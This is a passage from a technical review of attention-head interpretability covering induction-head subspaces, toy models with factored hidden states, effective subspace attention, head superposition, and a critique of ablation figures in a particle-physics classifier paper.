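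The losses on ordinary text also make it doubtful that the chosen plane is specific to induction. A rise of 8.1 nats divides the typical probability of the right token by about 3,300, so the Pythia models can hardly predict text after the deletion. The GPT-2 models keep more of their ability, but even in GPT-2 small the loss rises three times as much as when all 30 heads of the community are ablated (0.51 nats).

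Wang points out that in GPT-2 small the loss on the first random block rose only from 12.56 to 12.84, while the loss on the second rose from 0.25 to 11.89. So the gain disappears because the model stops copying. But random tokens are unpredictable anyway, so a steady loss on the first block is no evidence that the model's other abilities survive.

### Reading a common signal and writing to different places

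The plane is shared in that many components align with it. The score combines reading and writing matrices from all heads, and the deletion removes the plane for every component at once, so neither shows that the induction heads themselves read from or write to the plane.

The deletion could work entirely through earlier heads. A previous-token head needs information about position to find the token before the current one. Without that information, the induction heads would lose the signal they match in their keys and stop copying, even if they made no use of the plane. Ablating 4.11 alone removes only 1.9% of the gain, so the deletion would have to disrupt several sources of that signal at once, which is possible because it affects the whole stream.

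Even if all the induction heads do read one common signal, they may write to different places. Let p be the strength of that signal. For a given token to be copied, suppose that head i writes an amount gᵢ, which depends on p and on the text, along its own direction uᵢ. The heads' total write is

g₁(p, text) · u₁ + g₂(p, text) · u₂ + …

If every gᵢ is zero without the signal, removing the signal silences all the heads, whether the u's are parallel or perpendicular. Deleting the plane would therefore destroy induction in both cases, so the result can't show whether the heads write to separate subspaces or a shared one.

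Separate control also requires the ratio between the amounts to vary, because amounts that always rise and fall in proportion act as a single control. A common signal makes this harder, but the heads' different specialities make it possible. On a one-token match, 5.1 puts less than half as much attention on the right token as 5.5 does, and on a long match the gap narrows considerably. If the two heads write in different directions, a later layer could use the ratio to distinguish a long match from a short one, but if they write along the same direction, only their total reaches later layers.

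The data support parts of this account. Ablations in the small model show that several induction heads can use the same previous-token head, and the weights of GPT-2 small are consistent with the same arrangement. Attention measurements show that induction heads respond differently to the same text. But none of these studies compares the directions that two induction heads write when they copy the same token, so whether they use separate write subspaces remains untested.

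One could run heads 5.1 and 5.5 on long matches with the same next token and measure the angle between their outputs. Strengthening each output in turn would show whether the two affect later layers differently. To find where the plane matters, one could delete it only from the queries and keys of the previous-token heads and, in a separate test, only from the induction heads' outputs.

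## Small trained models where the right computation is known

Researchers who study a language model have to use the same measurements to infer both what it computes and how its heads divide the work. If they instead train a small transformer on data generated by a known random process, they can derive what an ideal predictor has to compute at each token, and only need to find out which heads compute it. They can use such models to test whether signals in separate subspaces have to come from separate heads.

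### Several hidden factors in one sequence

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on sequences that several hidden factors generate together. Each factor is a small random process with its own hidden state, and each visible token combines one output from every factor. To predict the next token, the model has to estimate each factor's state and update that estimate as tokens arrive. Each estimate takes three numbers, so separate estimates for five factors take 15, while describing every combination of their states takes 3⁵, or 243.

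The transformers learned a separate estimate for each factor. A linear regression recovered each estimate from the residual stream, and different factors occupied orthogonal subspaces. Before training, this orthogonal structure was absent, and covering 95% of the variation in the stream took about 100 dimensions. Models with streams of up to 480 dimensions still kept the factors separate, so lack of room does not explain the separation. When the factors depend on each other, separate estimates lose information, and *Transformers learn factored representations* reports that models gradually use more dimensions during training to recover it.

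*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) used models of this kind to ask whether orthogonal subspaces come with separate heads, and found that they need not. The reason lies in the sum that forms the residual stream. Let Pₙ be the projection onto factor n's subspace, which keeps the part of a vector inside that subspace and drops the rest. The attention layer's update to factor n at position i is then

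updateₙ(i) = Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · Pₙ W_O^h W_V^h x(j)

where h runs over the heads. Later layers receive only this total. If one head writes less and another makes up the difference, the predictions and the loss stay the same. The task therefore fixes the total for each factor and leaves its division among heads open, with three possible outcomes:

- A head specialises in one factor.
- Several heads jointly produce the update for one factor, although none of them produces it alone.
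- One head contributes to several factors by writing to several subspaces.

Which of these occurs depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the data-generating process. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues that determine how an earlier token's influence changes with distance. If that influence fades at the same rate for two factors, one attention pattern can serve both. If the influence changes sign with every step back, one head is not enough, at least when its OV matrix has the same effect at every position, because attention weights can't be negative.

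### Effective subspace attention

When individual attention patterns are unreadable, the paper combines them into a quantity it calls effective subspace attention, a single number that takes account of both where the heads attend and what their OV matrices write to a given subspace. The simplest case shows how this works. Suppose that head h copies the relevant part of each attended token into factor n's subspace, multiplied by a fixed number cₕₙ. The combined weight on position j is then

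Eₙ(i, j) = Σₕ cₕₙ · Aₕ(i, j)

Unlike an ordinary attention weight, it can be negative or greater than 1.

In this constructed example, heads P and Q serve two factors, X and Y. An ideal predictor's weights halve with each step back for both factors, and the weights for Y also alternate in sign. In X's subspace the multipliers are 12.5 for P and 2.5 for Q, and in Y's subspace they are 17.5 for P and −12.5 for Q.

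| Position | Attention of P | Attention of Q | Effective attention for X | Effective attention for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.60 | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
| One back | 0.20 | 0.60 | 4 | −4 |
| Two back | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Three back | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 | −1 |

Neither head's attention halves steadily or changes sign, but the two sums are exact. A researcher who examined P and Q separately would find no head for X or Y.

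Ablating the heads is just as confusing. Suppose the tokens are uncorrelated and we measure the damage to each factor by the squared error in its weights.

| Heads removed | Error for X | Error for Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 66.4 | 130.2 |
| Q | 2.7 | 66.4 |
| Both | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Interaction | +15.9 | −111.6 |

For Y, removing both heads does less damage than removing P alone, because P and Q write to Y's subspace with opposite signs and each corrects the other. For X, they write with the same sign, and the interaction is positive. The two heads therefore look partly interchangeable for X and dependent on each other for Y, even though the factors' subspaces are orthogonal.

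A different pair of heads can produce the same totals. One attends only to the current token and the token two back, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The other attends to the tokens one and three back, with the same two weights. Multipliers of 10 and 5 on the two heads give the weights for X, and 10 and −5 give those for Y. For either factor, removing the first head now raises the loss by 68, removing the second raises it by 17, and removing both raises it by 85, so the effects add exactly. The task, the subspaces and the total update are the same as before, so in this example, whether the effects add depends on how training happened to divide the computation between the heads.

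### Heads that write opposing terms

Researchers have used other small models to study attention head superposition, which Chughtai and colleagues had set out to find in factual recall. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) analyses one that learned a set of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Every rule starts with the token [0]. For example, [0] … [1] predicts [4], while [0] … [2] predicts [5].

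A head that attends to [0] can't apply both rules, since its OV circuit receives only the attended token and writes the same thing whether the current token is [1] or [2]. Anthropic had therefore described the task as one that forces the model to spread its rules over several heads. The later analysis found that two heads can implement a large number of these rules with zero loss:

- Head 0 always attends to the current token and raises the answer that would be right if [0] had appeared.
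- Head 1 attends to [0] if it is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the negative of head 0's output.

Suppose the current token is [1], each write has size 4, and there are ten possible next tokens. If [0] has appeared, the logit of [4] is 4 + 0 = 4. If not, it is 4 − 4 = 0, and the model gives all ten tokens equal probability, as it should. The table shows how much the loss rises when we remove each head, calculated from these numbers.

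| Heads removed | [0] has appeared | [0] has not appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 2.15 | 0.30 |
| Head 1 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Both | 2.15 | 0 |

Alone, head 0 seems to implement the rule that [4] follows [1], which is false whenever [0] is missing. Head 1 seems to implement the opposite rule. The condition that [0] must be present appears only in the sum of the two heads. It comes from the softmax in head 1, where [0] takes attention away from the current token. When [0] is missing, the heads' individual effects sum to 1.75, but their joint effect is zero. The effects do add exactly in logits, because both heads write directly to the output. Both heads also write along the same line, so heads that share a direction can have opposite functions.

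Models trained on this task did not separate the two jobs so cleanly. Instead, each head handled a subset of the rules. After finding the two-head algorithm, Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right name, at least in the strict sense, where features are directions in activation space. A network can look as if it has squeezed many rules into too few heads when researchers have listed the rules in a form the network does not use.

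A related arrangement arises if the current token never changes and the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Suppose each earlier token is 1, 2 or 3, and every unordered pair has its own answer. Head X attends to the lowest token present and head Y to the highest. Each head adds 1 to every answer that is still possible given the token it attends to. For the pair (1,2), head X attends to the 1 and raises the answers for (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3). Head Y attends to the 2, which means there is no 3, so it raises only the answers for (1,2) and (2,2). The right answer gets 2 and every other answer gets at most 1. The scheme works for all six pairs, although on most of them one head alone leaves several answers tied.

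Here too, the task does not require two heads, because a single head could divide its attention equally between the two tokens. With full attention, let a token add 1.5 to the answer for a pair of itself and 1 to the answer for each mixed pair that contains it. When the input is 1 and 2, each token gets half the attention, so (1,2) scores 1 and its closest rivals, (1,1) and (2,2), score 0.75. Finding two heads that make sense only together therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the capacity to use one.

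### More functions than heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a model with more functions than heads. The model has only two heads and is trained to reproduce the combined output of five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. It learns how much of each feature's pattern to put into each head, and it must mix the OV matrices in the same proportions.

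The cost of this compression follows from the algebra. Let mₖ be the pair of numbers that assigns feature k to the two heads. Writing Aₖ for its attention pattern and Vₖ for its OV matrix, the two heads together produce

Σ (mₖ · mₗ) × (what Vₗ would write with pattern Aₖ), summed over all k and l

The terms with k = l are the wanted ones. The others combine one feature's attention with another feature's content, and they vanish only if mₖ and mₗ are perpendicular. At most two nonzero pairs of numbers can be perpendicular to each other, so a model that uses all five features must have some interference.

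Anthropic found that the five pairs formed a geometry much like that in earlier toy models that store more features than they have dimensions. This depended on sparse OV matrices, in which most entries are zero. With dense matrices, superposition mostly disappeared, probably because an unwanted term changes only a few numbers when the matrices are sparse, so mixing features does little harm there.

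In such a model, no head has a function of its own, and ablating one head removes part of several features. The experiment shows that training can find a compressed arrangement when one is useful. But Anthropic built five features into the data and supplied their attention patterns, so the experiment does not show whether language models contain features of this kind.

### A classifier from particle physics

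Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how similar heads are and what happens when they are removed in pairs. Their transformer predicts whether a top quark started a jet, which is a spray of particles produced by a collision in an accelerator. The jets are simulated, so the right label is known, though no theory specifies what each layer should compute. The model has 16 heads in four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers.

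Rai and Ganguly selected the six heads that matter most and computed the cosine similarity between their mean outputs over 3,000 jets. They then set heads to zero, one at a time and in pairs, and measured the drop in the logit difference between the two labels. The table shows all four pairs from the same layer and five of the eleven pairs from different layers. L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0.

| Pair | Same layer | Cosine | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Interaction |
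|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H2 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.732 | 2.244 | −1.512 |
| L1H0, L1H3 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.738 | 2.236 | −1.498 |
| L1H1, L1H3 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.638 | 2.136 | −1.498 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.638 | 1.375 | −0.738 |
| L0H1, L1H3 | No | 0.07 | 2.570 | 3.011 | −0.441 |
| L0H1, L3H3 | No | 0.05 | 1.725 | 2.057 | −0.332 |
| L0H2, L1H3 | No | 0.11 | 2.250 | 2.230 | +0.020 |
| L1H3, L3H3 | No | 0.47 | 2.019 | 2.043 | −0.024 |
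| L1H1, L3H3 | No | 0.48 | 1.184 | 1.182 | +0.002 |

Rai and Ganguly's figures don't support the idea that heads interact when they share a subspace and add when they don't. Their conclusions appear to support it, since they say that heads with similar outputs are redundant and that heads from different clusters contribute almost independently.

The joint effects for the same-layer pairs are suspicious. The sums give single effects of 1.512 for L0H1, 0.732 for L0H2, 0.738 for L1H0, 0.638 for L1H1 and 1.499 for L1H3. In all four same-layer pairs, the joint effect equals the smaller of the two single effects, to within rounding. None of the eleven cross-layer pairs shows this pattern. Four such matches are hard to explain unless only one head was off during each measurement, which would happen if masking a second head in a layer switched the first one back on. The interaction of −1.512 would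 then just be the missing effect of L0H1. This is an inference from the published numbers, and checking the code or repeating the four ablations would settle it.

The sign is also wrong for the redundancy the paper describes, in which one head compensates when the other is missing. Compensation would make the joint effect of removing both heads larger than the sum of their separate effects, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but the reported joint effect is smaller. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that removing L0H2 repairs half of the damage from removing L0H1, which suggests that the two heads oppose each other.

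The similarity score doesn't measure subspaces either. Suppose one head writes (10, ±1, 0) and another writes (10, 0, ±1), with the signs depending on the jet. Their mean outputs are identical, so the cosine is 1, but the parts that vary from jet to jet are perpendicular. Conversely, two heads can write to the same subspace and have perpendicular means.

Among heads in different layers, similarity does not predict interaction in the expected direction. L3H3 has a cosine of 0.45 to 0.48 with the layer 1 heads, yet its effects and theirs nearly add up, with interactions between −0.13 and zero. L0H1 has a cosine below 0.15 with every head outside its own layer, but its interactions with them run from −0.31 to −0.44. When Rai and Ganguly changed L0H1's output, the later heads' outputs changed more than when they changed any other head's. Part of L0H1's effect therefore probably passes through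 the later heads, which would explain the negative interactions.

### From toy models to language models

One counterexample from a small model is enough to refute a general rule. The factored sequences show that orthogonal subspaces do not imply separate heads, and the skip-trigram algorithm shows that a head's own effect can be misleading even when logits add exactly. Neither example shows how common these arrangements are in language models.

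Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for evidence in an 18-layer transformer and described their results as preliminary. They trained a replacement for one attention layer, made of 100,000 features. Each feature detects something at an earlier token, moves it using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes it along one direction. A second version restricted each feature to a single head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more of its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

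Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that features are spread across heads. But a mixture of patterns is more flexible than one pattern, so it may also fit better when several complete heads do the same job. For example, if two induction heads respond to different lengths of match, an induction feature might fit better using both, even though each head makes sense alone. Many of the learned features also used nearly the same mixture of heads but moved different information, so a given set of heads writes along many directions.

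Jermyn and colleagues also compared layers 4 and 10, which contain clear induction heads. Describing the value vectors of both layers with one shared set of features took about half as many active features as using a separate set for each layer. They regard this as significant evidence of representations that cross layers. Some overlap is expected, though, because heads in both layers have access to whatever stays in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10.

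A year later, in *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still had no confirmed example of a feature spread over several heads in a real language model. They suspect such features exist, but say it isn't clear that existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, reproduce anything that happens in real heads. Most of the query and key components that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found in a small language model have some weight in every head of their layer, which the paper calls weak evidence for such features.

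The evidence is better for heads that do several jobs. Luger and colleagues studied an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. It also attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the parts of long words. The three behaviours form distinct clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. A head can write unrelated signals along different directions, so later layers can tell them apart without help from another head. They would need other neurons to tell apart the meanings of a single neuron, which writes along only one direction. One head could therefore supply several controls, provided that the strengths of its signals vary separately.

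Effective subspace attention is also hard to apply to a language model because it requires knowing which subspace belongs to which variable. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studied variables that change independently within a text. In pretrained models, their joint states combined additively, as in the toy models, but their subspaces were not orthogonal and shared information. Projecting the heads' outputs onto one variable's subspace would therefore pick up part of another's signal. The inhibition heads of GPT-2 small are more promising to test, since the query matrix of a later head, name-mover 9.9, already identifies the directions it reads. Adding up what heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 write along each of those directions, token by token, would show whether each head carries a readable signal or only their sum does.
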